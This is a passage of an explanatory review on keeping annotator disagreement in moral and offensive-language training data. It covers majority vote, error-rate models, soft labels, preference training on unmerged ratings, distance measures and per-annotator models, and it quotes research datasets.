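# Keeping annotator disagreement in moral training data: soft labels, annotator models and jury learning

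## What annotators disagree about and how majority vote settles it

Many AI systems learn from examples that people have already judged. To build software that finds abusive comments, for example, a company might collect a few thousand comments, pay people to mark each one as abusive or acceptable, and adjust a model until its outputs match the marks. Researchers call these people annotators and their marks labels. Since one person can make a mistake or hold an unusual view, dataset builders often ask three or five annotators to label the same item. Their labels differ on some items, but most training methods need a single correct answer for each. Combining several labels into one is called aggregation, and the result is called the gold label, or ground truth.

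Chatbots learn from human judgments in a slightly different way. In preference training, raters compare or score a language model's responses, and developers adjust the model towards the responses the raters preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate scoring model to the raters' choices and use it to train the language model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the scoring model and trains the language model on the choices themselves. Raters disagree here too. One may think a refusal is sensible while another finds it preachy, and the developer must still decide which way to adjust the model.

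Projects usually settle disagreement by majority vote, giving each item the label chosen by the most annotators. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) lists majority vote among the standard baselines and points out that it assumes all annotators are equally reliable. Some projects instead average the labels or ask an expert to decide, as *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) describes. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on annotation from seven research venues and still calls majority vote the standard practice.

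### One comment, five labels

Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, built a dataset of 10,753 English tweets about Covid-19, the 2020 US presidential election and the Black Lives Matter movement. Five American crowd workers marked each tweet as offensive or not offensive. One tweet, which the researchers reworded slightly so nobody could trace it, reads, "@user is outing #BLACK_LIVES_MATTER as a cult! HE IS CORRECT!" Three of the five workers found it acceptable and two found it offensive.

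Under majority vote the tweet enters the training file with the label "not offensive". Its entry then looks exactly like the entry for "Stand for something or else fall for anything", a tweet that all five workers passed. During training, a classifier produces a probability *p* that the tweet is not offensive, and the usual penalty for a tweet with this label is −log *p*. A model that gives 0.60, which happens to be the true share of workers who passed the tweet, pays a penalty of 0.51. A model that gives 0.99 pays 0.01. Training therefore pushes the model towards near-certainty about a tweet that divided its readers, and the two dissenting labels have no effect on the sum. (A soft label, which uses the 60–40 split itself as the target, would change that.)

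Majority vote discards roughly one in six labels (9,280 of 53,765) in the dataset of Leonardelli and colleagues. Annotators agreed unanimously on about 42% of the tweets, split four to one on 29% and split three to two on 28%. An ordinary sample of tweets would probably lose a smaller share, because the researchers wanted hard cases. They ran five automatic classifiers over 400,000 tweets and deliberately over-sampled the small part on which the classifiers disagreed.

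Close votes also make poor targets. *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025) uses the same tweets, takes the majority label as the truth, and cites earlier results in which classifiers' F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) fell from about 0.91 on unanimous tweets to 0.62 on 3–2 splits. Some of that drop comes from difficult texts and some from the scoring. A classifier that gives the cult tweet the two dissenters' label is marked wrong, although 40% of the annotators chose that label.

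Majority vote may overrule the same people again and again, which does more damage than if different people lost each time. Munir and colleagues argue that it works as a form of demographic discrimination and that the result typically defaults to a Western, white and male point of view. They cite many papers for the claim of discrimination but only two for the claim about whose view prevails, so the latter is best read as a finding about particular datasets. Still, a group that supplies one annotator in five can agree on every item and never win a vote unless others join it.

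### Four reasons for a split

A 3–2 vote can come about in several ways, and only some of them have anything to do with morals.

Carelessness is the least interesting cause of disagreement. In *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023) went back to the same tweets to find out why annotators had disagreed. They found that an annotator had marked "In a singular voice, art across the world.." as offensive. Inattention seems the most likely explanation.

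Annotators also disagree about ambiguous texts. One tweet repeats a headline in which armed white bystanders taunt people protesting over the killing of George Floyd. Readers who don't realise it is a headline take the taunt for the writer's own instead of reading it as news. Missing context has a similar effect. "Should a thrown this clowns bike off the bridge!" might be a threat or a joke between friends, and annotators can't tell which without the rest of the conversation.

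Annotators who read a text the same way can still label it differently when the instructions are unclear. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, asked people to name the relation between a drug and a disease in medical sentences. One sentence said that patients with kidney failure who received gadolinium agents showed signs of a form of fibrosis. Some annotators chose "cause" and others chose "side effect". Both answers fit, because the categories overlap and the task gave no workable way to choose between them.

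The remaining source of disagreement is a difference in values or experience. One tweet in the set calls Black Lives Matter a terrorist organisation. The sentence is clear without more context, and the instructions are no vaguer than for any other tweet, but readers differ over whether it is a harsh political opinion or an attack on people who protest against racism. A contested item is one that careful annotators disagree about for this kind of reason. The cult tweet looks like one too.

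Sandri and colleagues tried to count these causes. A linguist read 1,518 tweets with 3–2 votes and assigned a main cause to each: subjectivity for 996, ambiguity for 302, missing information for 218 and sloppy work for 2. By that count, the annotators' own outlook explains roughly two thirds of the close votes. But nobody asked the annotators for their reasons, and the linguist inferred "personal bias" largely from the topic being divisive. A second linguist who labelled 200 of the tweets agreed only moderately with the first, and about 40% of the tweets received more than one cause. Sloppy work is rare partly because Leonardelli's team had already removed workers who did badly on test tweets. The scheme also has no category for unclear instructions. Many of the "subjective" disagreements are about swearing, as in "I love this shit! #BlackLivesMatter", which three workers called offensive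 and two did not. A line in the guidelines on whether swearing at nobody in particular counts as offensive might have settled most of those.

### Why the labels alone cannot tell these apart

We cannot tell from the five labels alone why the annotators disagreed. Suppose the cult tweet is not offensive, but each annotator gets tweets like it wrong 40% of the time through haste. The chance that five randomly drawn annotators split 3–2 in favour of "not offensive" is 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4², or about 0.35. The chance is the same if nobody makes mistakes but 40% of the population sincerely finds the tweet offensive. Every other split also has the same probability in both cases. Hiring five thousand annotators would not help, since about 40% would answer "offensive" either way.

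Telling an annotator's convictions from slips takes more than one label per person. One option is to ask the same people again later, since only convictions should persist. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) did this for four language tasks in *Consistency is Key*. They took 50 items per task on which earlier annotators had disagreed strongly, with the offensive-language items coming from the same Leonardelli dataset. Sixteen crowd workers labelled everything twice, two weeks apart. On average they repeated their earlier label 74.2% of the time, and no individual exceeded 81.5%. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, an earlier experiment, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) found almost the same average, 74.5%, for hate speech, where labels depend on the annotator's emotional and moral reactions.

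When annotators labeled the offensive tweets a second time, they repeated their first label 74.4% of the time. If each of five annotators independently repeated their label with that probability, a second round would reverse a 3–2 majority about 39% of the time. The gold label of the cult tweet may therefore depend a good deal on the day the workers saw it.

Two different workers disagreed on an offensive tweet 31.7% of the time, and a single worker disagreed with their own earlier answer 25.6% of the time. The gap is about six points, so stable differences between people seem to explain only a modest part of the disagreement on these tweets. This is hard to reconcile with the linguists' estimate that two thirds of close votes come from subjectivity. The two results may be compatible, because someone can be sincerely torn about a moral question and answer differently on different days, but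 then a label, including a dissenting one, records a passing state of mind more than a settled view.

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use annotators' consistency to identify why they disagree. An item should be subjective if people disagree with one another but stick to their own answers, and ambiguous or difficult if they also change their own answers. To test this, two experts read the items and marked each as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their labels were not significantly related to the measured consistency, and they agreed little with each other. Their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.26 for the offensive tweets and lower for two of the other tasks. The study is small, with 16 annotators and 50 items per task, and Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that inattention may explain some of the changed answers. Still, the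 results suggest that separating value conflicts from confusion, item by item, is harder than the list of four causes implies.

The other option is to follow the same annotators across many items. A person who marks attacks on protest movements as offensive forty times in a row is probably not being careless. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a statistical framework that divides the variation in labels into item difficulty, each annotator's lasting tendencies, and interactions between particular people. In its case study, stable tendencies and consistent alignments among annotators explained much of the disagreement, and item difficulty alone did not. Neither this case study nor the re-labelling results can outweigh the other. The proportion of conviction to noise evidently varies between datasets, and it can't be measured in a dataset with one anonymous label per person.

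### One hidden answer or several views

For a long time most researchers did not see this as a problem, because they assumed that every item had one true label and that disagreement meant somebody had made a mistake. The classic example comes from medicine. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates from patient records even when the patient's true response is unavailable.

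In the notation that Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, use for this family of models, item *i* has a hidden true label *z*ᵢ, annotator *j* gives it the label *y*ᵢⱼ, and *a*ⱼ stands for that annotator's error rates, for example how often they answer "offensive" when the truth is "not offensive". The probability of all the labels on one item is then

P(labels on item *i*) = Σ p(*z*ᵢ) × Π p(*y*ᵢⱼ | *z*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ)

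where the sum runs over the possible true labels and the product over the annotators. The procedure looks for the error rates that make the labels in the whole dataset most probable. It begins with a guess at the true labels, for which majority vote will do, and works out how often each annotator departs from the guess. Then it revises the guess, giving more weight to annotators with low error rates, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle.

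This can overturn a majority. Suppose the three workers who labelled the cult tweet "not offensive" have been right 60% of the time, the two who labelled it "offensive" have been right 90% of the time, and both labels were equally likely to begin with. The odds of "not offensive" are then (0.6/0.4)³ × (0.1/0.9)², or 1 to 24, so the tweet is labelled "offensive".

But "right" here means matching the answers that the procedure has inferred from everyone's labels. If the two objectors regularly mark as offensive what most other workers let pass, the procedure will assign them a high false-alarm rate and give their objection to the cult tweet very little weight. It can't distinguish a minority's settled moral outlook from a systematic mistake, because both lead to the same error rates. As Xu and Jurgens point out, these models assume that disagreement reflects unreliable annotators and never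 an item that allows two answers.

Dawid and Skene's method deserves its reputation when a true answer exists. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports simulations of annotators sorting products into categories, in which the method recovered the right category six to seven percentage points more often than majority vote. The simulations assigned each product a true category in advance. That is reasonable for price statistics, since a carton of milk does belong under one heading. For the cult tweet, no one can say what correct label such a gain in accuracy would be measured against.

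Aroyo and Welty made the best-known early attack on the assumption, listing seven "myths" of annotation. The first two are that each example has one correct interpretation and that disagreement is bad. In their medical work, everyone agreed on a sentence that called antibiotics the first treatment for typhus. People split over a sentence that said DDT was used to control the insects that spread typhus when antibiotics were scarce in wartime. Their disagreement reflected the wording of the second sentence, which only hints that antibiotics treat typhus. Aroyo and Welty therefore proposed keeping the count of every answer for every sentence. They found that the pattern of answers stabilized at around 15 annotators, three times as many as judged each tweet above.

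Their philosophical claim that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative and closely tied to consensus goes much further than their data. One can reject this claim and still keep the two dissenting labels on the cult tweet, for instance because one thinks there is a right answer and does not trust a vote of five strangers to find it. They also did not welcome all dissent in practice. They gave the label "low quality" to any worker who consistently disagreed with the crowd and agreed with no other worker.

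Perspectivism is the view that annotators' separate labels should be kept instead of being merged into one gold label. The name comes from a manifesto by Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023) later published a conference version under the same title. The view has a weak and a strong form, and the definition of the weak form has changed. For Basile and colleagues, weak perspectivists collect many labels per item but usually still reduce them to one, mostly by some kind of vote. *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024) describes weak perspectivism as only collecting and analysing the separate labels. In both accounts, strong perspectivists also use the separate labels to train the model, test it, or both.

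For the cult tweet, a weak perspectivist publishes all five labels, perhaps studies who objected, and may still train the classifier on "not offensive". A strong perspectivist changes the training. The easiest way, according to Basile and colleagues, is to include the tweet in the training data five times, labelled "not offensive" three times and "offensive" twice, which works with existing training methods. More elaborate approaches include training models to predict each annotator's label separately.

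The manifesto also warns against treating every low agreement score as a clash of values. It cites a kappa of only 0.25 for the grading of ovarian cancer slides. Pathologists presumably disagree here because the slides are hard to read, not because their values differ, and most people would say that some of them have missed a fact about the patient.

### Asking for a view or asking for a rule to be applied

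Whether a dissenting label is an error depends partly on the annotators' instructions. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive annotation, which asks for the annotator's own view, from prescriptive annotation, which asks the annotator to apply a given rule. Descriptive annotation resembles an opinion survey and suits a researcher who wants to know what people think, while prescriptive annotation suits a social media company that wants to enforce its content policy consistently.

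In an experiment to show the difference, three groups of 20 annotators judged the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Pairs of annotators agreed 74% of the time, with a kappa of 0.20. The second group received detailed guidelines and had to say whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. Agreement rose to 94% and kappa to 0.78. The third group got the same question as the second but only a short definition, and its agreement was about as low as the first group's (73%, kappa 0.15). Asking about criteria therefore didn't raise agreement without the detailed guidelines. Annotators who had only the short definition seem to have relied on their own opinions.

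Aroyo and Welty would give the 94% little weight. They argue that detailed guidelines only artificially raise agreement scores, because they force people to give answers they may not believe. They cite guidelines that required annotators to label a sentence about Monica Lewinsky getting away from the nation's capital as locating her there. This objection is strong for a survey of opinion but weaker for a company enforcing a policy, because the company isn't trying to learn what annotators believe. The question then is whether the rule is a good one.

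Under the descriptive question, the two workers who object to the cult tweet and the three who don't are all truthfully reporting their own reactions. None of them can be wrong unless they misread the tweet or clicked the wrong button. The 3–2 split is the result of the survey, and a majority vote discards the information the survey set out to collect. Under the other procedure, workers apply guidelines and can be wrong. If the guidelines say that a post is offensive only if it attacks people for their race, religion or sex, and that criticism of political movements is always allowed, the two objectors have made an error, and outvoting them is a sensible way to correct it. If the guidelines instead say that calling a movement against racism a cult counts as an attack on the people it speaks for, the three who passed the tweet are wrong, and a majority vote puts their error into the gold label.

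In the prescriptive versions, the disagreement about values moves to whoever drafts the guidelines. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that the drafting may disregard minority beliefs if marginalised people take no part in it. They see one advantage in a written rule, which is that others can read and dispute it, as they can't with the outlook of five anonymous workers. They are most critical of datasets that never choose between the two approaches, which they think is most datasets. Because such a dataset neither surveys opinion nor applies a policy, nobody can tell afterwards whether its minority labels were dissent or mistakes.

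Frenda and colleagues note that perspectivist annotation belongs on the descriptive side. But annotators asked for their own view may not give it. Munir and colleagues describe annotators, particularly in poorer countries, who suppress their own judgment and guess what the client wants, because a client who dislikes an answer can refuse to pay. A worker in that position will try to guess the expected answer even to "Do you personally feel this is hateful?" The labels then show less disagreement than there is among the annotators, so some dissent is lost before any votes are counted.

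## Soft labels: training on the spread of judgments

Suppose five annotators read a story about a man who secretly reads his partner's messages because he suspects an affair. Three say what he did was wrong and two say it was not. A soft label is the share of annotators who chose each answer, so here it is 0.6 for "wrong" and 0.4 for "not wrong". A hard label, such as the one majority vote produces, puts 1 on one answer and 0 on the other. To train on soft labels, a developer changes only the target and keeps the same model and training procedure, so this way of keeping disagreement takes the least work.

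### The loss and its lowest point

For each story the model gives a probability *p*(c) to every possible answer c. If *q*(c) is the share of annotators who chose that answer, the cross-entropy loss is

L = −Σ *q*(c) log *p*(c)

where the sum runs over the answers. With a hard label only one term survives, and the loss shrinks to the −log *p* of ordinary majority-vote training. With two answers, let *q* be the share of annotators who said "wrong" and *p* the model's probability for "wrong". Then

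L = −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)

and the slope of this curve is (*p* − *q*) / (*p*(1 − *p*)). The slope is negative while *p* is below *q* and positive once *p* is above it, so the loss is lowest exactly where the model's probability equals the annotators' share. For the story about the messages, a prediction of 0.6 costs 0.67 and a prediction of 0.99 costs 1.85. Under the majority label the second prediction would have cost 0.01.

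The same holds for any number of answers, because the loss is the sum of two terms. The first is the entropy of the annotators' votes, which measures how divided they were and does not depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the votes and the prediction, which is zero when the two match and positive otherwise.

Basile and colleagues suggested entering an item in the training data once per annotator. This is equivalent to training on soft labels, as long as the model gets no information about who gave which label and all items have the same number of annotators. The five copies of the story have a total loss of −3 log *p* − 2 log(1 − *p*), which is five times the soft-label loss and therefore lowest at the same *p*. If the number of annotators varies, a story with fifty labels counts ten times as much as a story with five when the developer enters copies,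 but the two count equally when the developer uses soft labels.

In principle, even one label per story would be enough if the developer drew it at random from that story's annotators. Over many similar stories, about 60% of the drawn labels would be "wrong", and the loss would again be lowest at 0.6. The estimate would be noisier, but it would still reflect the minority's judgments, which a majority vote removes.

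Five votes are a small sample, though. If three of five annotators call an act wrong, that result is statistically compatible with anywhere from about 15% to 95% of the wider population agreeing. A model evens out some of this noise by learning from many similar stories, but each soft label based on five votes is only a rough estimate. For this or other reasons, some developers keep the gold label as the main target. Xu and Jurgens describe one such model, which learns the spread of votes only as a side task, to curb overconfidence on ambiguous texts.

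### From a share to a verdict

A moderation filter has to remove a comment or leave it up, so it must convert a probability into a decision, usually with a cut-off at 0.5. A model that has learned the soft label perfectly gives the story 0.6, so the output is "wrong", which is also the majority's verdict. When there are only two possible answers, this cut-off makes a perfect soft-label model return the majority's verdict on every item. The two dissenters affect only the probability, which people outside the company may never see.

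The deployer could instead draw the verdict at random according to the model's probabilities. The output is then "not wrong" 40% of the time, and over many such stories the minority gets its share of the verdicts. But two people who submit the same story may get opposite answers. A drawn verdict also matches a randomly chosen annotator less often than the majority's verdict does, in 52% of cases (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) rather than 60%. A deployer who wants to agree with as many people as possible on each item will therefore prefer the cut-off. The deployer could also use another decision rule or show users the split, but training on soft labels does not determine which option to use.

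### Verdicts from a Reddit forum

*SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) was an early use of this idea on moral data. The researchers collected 32,766 stories from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did, or are thinking of doing, and ask whether they are in the wrong. Other members reply with one of five verdicts: the author is wrong, the other person is wrong, everybody is, nobody is, or the story needs more information. The dataset includes 626,714 verdicts, with a median of eight per story. One author had shut the door on a salesperson before he could speak, and all seven commenters sided with the author. Many other stories divided the forum, so the researchers trained their models to predict the whole spread of verdicts.

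They also noticed that the usual output is ambiguous. A probability of 0.5 can represent a confident prediction that people are evenly split, or a prediction that everyone will agree, with either answer equally likely. To distinguish these cases, their model outputs a positive number for each answer instead of a probability. Each number divided by the total is the predicted share of people choosing that answer, and a larger total means a more confident prediction. With two answers, the outputs (1, 1) and (50, 50) both predict an even split. Under (1, 1) every possible share is equally likely, while under (50, 50) the share is very likely between 0.4 and 0.6. This output layer is called a Dirichlet-multinomial layer, and training maximizes the probability it assigns to the observed vote counts.

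Because people differ, even a perfect model cannot reach a loss of zero here. Lourie and colleagues estimated that a model that predicted the true share of people making each judgment, without information about which individuals voted, would have a cross-entropy of 0.735 on their development data. RoBERTa, a language model of the time, scored 1.043 when trained on majority labels and 1.027 when trained on soft labels. The Dirichlet version also scored 1.027. Soft labels thus closed about a twentieth of the gap. The stories were long and complicated, and the model's difficulty interpreting them evidently mattered far more than the form of the labels.

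When Lourie and colleagues entered every verdict as a separate example, the score was 1.045, no better than with majority labels. They suspect that stories with thousands more votes than others dominated the training. In a companion set of 10,000 simpler comparisons between two actions, each pair had the same number of annotators, and training on separate verdicts gave nearly the same results as training on soft labels, as expected mathematically.

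Each share in this dataset is a proportion of the forum members who chose to comment. Lourie and colleagues warn that one community's norms may not suit another, and soft labels don't correct for who commented.

### Chatbots trained on unmerged ratings

Preference training can also use soft labels. In DPO, each training example pairs an accepted response with a rejected one. In its simplest form the loss is −log σ(*d*), where σ turns any number into a probability and *d* measures how far training has shifted the model's odds towards the accepted response. If three raters prefer response A and two prefer response B, and the developer keeps all five judgments, the average loss is −0.6 log σ(*d*) − 0.4 log σ(−*d*). This is lowest when σ(*d*) = 0.6, where the model's odds of giving A over B are 1.5 times what they were before training. If the developer keeps only the majority's preference, the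 loss keeps falling however far the model moves towards A.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of keeping the ratings. They recruited 1,095 people, nearly all from the United States and Germany. Each person rated five chatbot responses on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, using a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". For toxicity, this gave 5,475 ratings of 1,761 responses, about three per response, and raters disagreed on roughly 85% of them. The researchers handled the disagreement in five ways, trained seven open language models with DPO on each version, and pooled the results across models.

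| Handling of disagreement | Ratings left (calculated) | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | about 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings, rounded to the nearest point | about 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | about 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | about 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | about 260 | −0.039 |

The changes are relative to the same models without this training, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ali and colleagues conclude that keeping disagreement works about 53% better than taking the majority vote, and that dissenting judgments contain information that matters for safety.

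The result for averaging counts against this reading. Averaging makes ratings of 1, 3 and 5 indistinguishable from three ratings of 3, yet it did almost as well as keeping all the ratings, and Ali and colleagues treat the two as comparable. Most of the benefit therefore remains when disagreement is removed. A likely source of that benefit is the strength of people's opinions. If one rater strongly agrees that a response is toxic and two mildly disagree, the average moves to the middle of the scale while the majority rating stays at "disagree". Another of their experiments supports this explanation, since the fall in toxicity shrank from 0.242 to 0.198 when they reduced the five-point scale to a yes or no.

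Majority vote was also a weak baseline here. With two or three raters and five possible ratings, votes often tie, and the researchers broke ties at random. The majority label must often have been one randomly chosen person's rating, which would explain why it did barely better than the version that used one rater throughout.

The amount of data probably matters too. Ali and colleagues used equal numbers of ratings for each group when comparing demographic groups, and datasets of the same size when comparing DPO with another training method. For the five ways of handling disagreement, they don't report training-set sizes or say whether they matched them. Keeping every rating leaves about three times as many ratings as picking one rater, although in theory both have the same training target. The version restricted to full agreement had perhaps a twentieth of the ratings, so its poor result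 may be due almost entirely to a shortage of examples. The amount of data can't explain why averaging beat majority vote, since both leave one rating per response, but it could explain much of the other variation in results.

The setting was narrow. The researchers selected prompts with gender-related keywords from collections meant to provoke bad answers, such as a question about why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". All seven models were versions whose makers had removed or weakened their safety training, so there was a lot of toxicity to reduce. The same ratings might have quite a different effect on a commercial chatbot that already refuses such prompts.

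GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers. Two experts checked 50 answers and agreed with its scores about 85% of the time, which is reasonable support for using the scores as a rough measure. But a lower score means that the answers moved towards language GPT-4o-mini rates as acceptable, which sometimes must conflict with the outvoted raters' views. In this study, men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. If an outvoted rater found a blunt answer harmless, respecting that view would mean a smaller fall in toxicity. The DPO arithmetic also suggests a smaller fall, since keeping dissent should weaken the push towards the majority's preferred response. The larger fall is useful to anyone who wants less toxic chatbots, but it is very little evidence that the answers better reflect minority views.

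Ali and colleagues found that the choice of raters matters. Models trained on women's ratings produced answers with toxicity scores 0.035 lower than models trained on men's. Training on liberal participants' ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.049 compared with conservative participants' ratings, and White participants' ratings raised it by 0.046 compared with Black participants' ratings. These differences are smaller than the gap between keeping all ratings and taking a majority vote, but they are easier to interpret because the groups supplied equal numbers of ratings.

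### Measuring the distance to the annotators

Comparing a model's predicted shares with the annotators' actual shares is a more direct test of whether it has kept a disagreement. Researchers use several measures for this, which sometimes give conflicting results. The table shows three of them for the story about the messages, where 60% of annotators said "wrong".

| Model's probability of "wrong" | Verdict at a 0.5 cut-off | Cross-entropy | Manhattan distance | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
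|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | wrong | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.40 | not wrong | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 0.90 | wrong | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| 0.99 | wrong | 1.85 | 0.78 | 0.14 |

Manhattan distance adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual share for each answer, so with two answers it is twice the error in either share. Jensen–Shannon divergence uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the predicted shares and the actual shares with the average of the two, then averages the results. On all three measures, a prediction of 0.40 scores better than one of 0.90, even though 0.40 gives the minority's verdict. A model can therefore get closer to the annotators' actual shares while becoming less accurate against the majority label.

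Cross-entropy is hard to interpret because a perfect prediction scores 0.67 on this story and 0 on a unanimous one. It also becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to an answer that somebody chose. LeWiDi (Learning with Disagreements), a series of competitions for models of this kind, used cross-entropy until its third edition. For that edition, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) replaced it with Manhattan distance for answers without an order and Wasserstein distance for rating scales, citing earlier findings that cross-entropy behaves in counterintuitive ways. Wasserstein distance measures how far the predicted votes would have to move along the scale to match the annotators' votes. If every annotator gave a 1, a model that predicts all 2s is off by one and a model that predicts all 5s is off by four, whereas Manhattan distance treats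 the two errors as equal.

Manhattan distance has its own fault, which is that it can give a better score to a model that ignores minority judgments. If 90% of a population would call each of many stories wrong, and five randomly drawn annotators judge each story, all five will say "wrong" about 59% of the time. A model that predicts the true share, 0.9, will have an average Manhattan distance of about 0.24 from the observed votes. A model that predicts 1.0 will have a lower average, 0.20, even though it leaves out the 10% who disagree. Cross-entropy avoids this problem because its average is lowest at the true share, however few annotators judge each story.

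### What changes on contested items

By these measures, soft labels usually bring models' predictions closer to their annotators' judgments. Muscato, Passaro and colleagues (2025), in *Perspectives in Play*, compared soft labels with majority labels on hate speech, abusive language, irony and stance towards controversial topics, using two language models for each. Jensen–Shannon divergence was lower with soft labels in all eight comparisons. Macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights rare and common answers equally, was higher in seven.

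Some of that improvement comes from poor baselines. On hate speech, one of the models trained on majority labels had a macro-F1 of 47.8, the score a model gets if it never flags anything. Muscato and colleagues also built their soft labels with a softmax, which exaggerates differences between counts, instead of using plain vote shares. A three-to-two vote becomes 0.73 and 0.27 rather than 0.6 and 0.4, so their models may have learned slightly more one-sided judgments than the annotators gave.

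A lower average distance can also have an uninteresting cause, as Bazaid and Zubiaga found in *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026). They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of each dialect judged whether the comments in that dialect were sexist. One Saudi comment described obedience and raising children as the wife's duty, and two of the three annotators called it sexist. The annotators split two to one on 34% of the comments.

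These splits seem to reflect annotators' convictions more than the splits over offensive tweets did. When the annotators unknowingly judged 96 comments a second time, they repeated their first label 93% of the time on average, compared with the 74% that Abercrombie and colleagues found. The comparison somewhat favors the Arabic study, because Abercrombie's team had picked items with strong disagreement.

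Bazaid and Zubiaga trained two Arabic language models on majority labels, on soft labels and on each annotator's labels separately. Accuracy against the majority label did not clearly change in any of 16 comparisons, as one would expect from a cut-off at 0.5. Average Manhattan distance within the dialects fell a little, from 0.508 with majority labels to 0.486 with soft labels and 0.470 with separate annotators.

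The researchers also looked at contested and unanimous comments separately. Soft labels brought the predictions closer to the annotators' judgments on contested comments in seven of eight cases, and moved them further away on unanimous comments in six. Both effects follow if the model simply becomes less confident about every comment, without learning which ones divide people. For example, suppose all its high probabilities fall by 0.1. On a comment that two of three annotators called sexist, going from 0.9 to 0.8 reduces the Manhattan distance by 0.2. On a comment that all three called sexist, going from 0.95 to 0.85 increases it by 0.2.

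Bazaid and Zubiaga also tested whether models could tell contested comments from unanimous ones. They measured how often a model was less certain about a random contested comment than about a random unanimous one. Guessing would succeed half the time. Their best model scored 67%, and a simple baseline that only weighs which words occur scored about 60%. When they told OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra that three Arabic speakers had judged a comment and asked how many had called it sexist, its average distance to the annotators fell from 0.467 to 0.398 on the combined test set. But on most test sets it was no better than the word baseline at separating contested comments from unanimous ones.

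Bazaid and Zubiaga still recommend soft labels to those who care most about contested comments, for example to send them to human reviewers, though their results give this only modest support. With three annotators, a single vote separates a contested comment from a unanimous one, so part of what the models failed to predict depended on which annotators happened to be hired.

Fifteen teams took part in the LeWiDi competition, which had two tasks. Teams predicted each item's soft label, meaning the share of annotators who chose each label, in one task and the label each annotator had given in the other. The four datasets covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another. None of them concerns moral judgment, so the results apply to moral data only by analogy.

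The same team won both tasks. It gave a large language model as many of an annotator's earlier labels as would fit and had it predict that annotator's next one. On irony, the predicted shares had a Manhattan distance of 0.422 from the real ones, or an error of about 21 percentage points per item. Always predicting the most frequent set of shares would have produced an error of about 26 points, so the winning 2025 system improved on that baseline by only about 5 points.

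All three top teams produced their soft labels by predicting each annotator's label and counting the predicted votes. Leonardelli and colleagues, the organisers, take this as a sign that understanding annotators' behaviour improves predictions overall. The irony results weaken that conclusion slightly, because a team that used no information about annotators and trained its model directly on Manhattan distance tied for first place on the irony data, with a score of 0.428. Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data, which favours systems that learn individual annotators' habits.

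### The same shares from different people

A soft label doesn't record who disagreed or why. Suppose the five annotators judge a second story, about a woman who lies to her employer to look after a sick friend, and again three say "wrong" and two say "not wrong". The same two people may have dissented both times because they put loyalty above rules, or the dissenters may have been different people with unrelated reasons. Either way, both stories get a soft label of 0.6. A developer who wanted to discount careless clicks and keep considered objections couldn't tell from the label which were which.

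This loss matters for any system that uses the shares to stand in for people. If the same three annotators condemned both acts and the other two excused both, a system that draws a verdict for each story independently will still condemn one act and excuse the other 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). That combination matches the moral outlook of none of the five annotators, although each share is exactly right. Avoiding this requires a record of which annotator gave which label, and a model that uses it.

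## Models that predict each annotator

An annotator model predicts how a particular person would label a new item. For the story about the man who read his partner's messages, it produces five predictions, one for each annotator, instead of a single share of 0.6. It does the same for the story about the woman who lied to her employer. A system can then pick one annotator at random and use that person's predicted verdicts on both stories. If the predictions are right, someone in the pool would give both of those verdicts.

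Predicting each annotator's labels is hard because most annotators see only a small part of the data. The labels form a table with a row for every text and a column for every annotator. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) uses 111,780 labels from 5,002 people on 22,360 online comments, so about one cell in a thousand is filled. An annotator model has to predict the empty cells and, when new texts arrive, whole new rows.

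### A shared encoder with one head per annotator

In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran give each annotator a separate output layer, or head, on top of a language model that everyone shares. The shared part, called the encoder, turns text *i* into a list of numbers *h*ᵢ. They used BERT, a small language model from Google, whose list has 768 numbers. Annotator *j*'s head weighs those numbers and turns the result into a probability for each possible answer:

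*p*ⱼ(*y* | text *i*) = softmax(*W*ⱼ*h*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ)

*W*ⱼ and *b*ⱼ are the weights that belong to annotator *j* alone, and the softmax makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training minimises the usual cross-entropy over the labels that exist and skips the empty cells:

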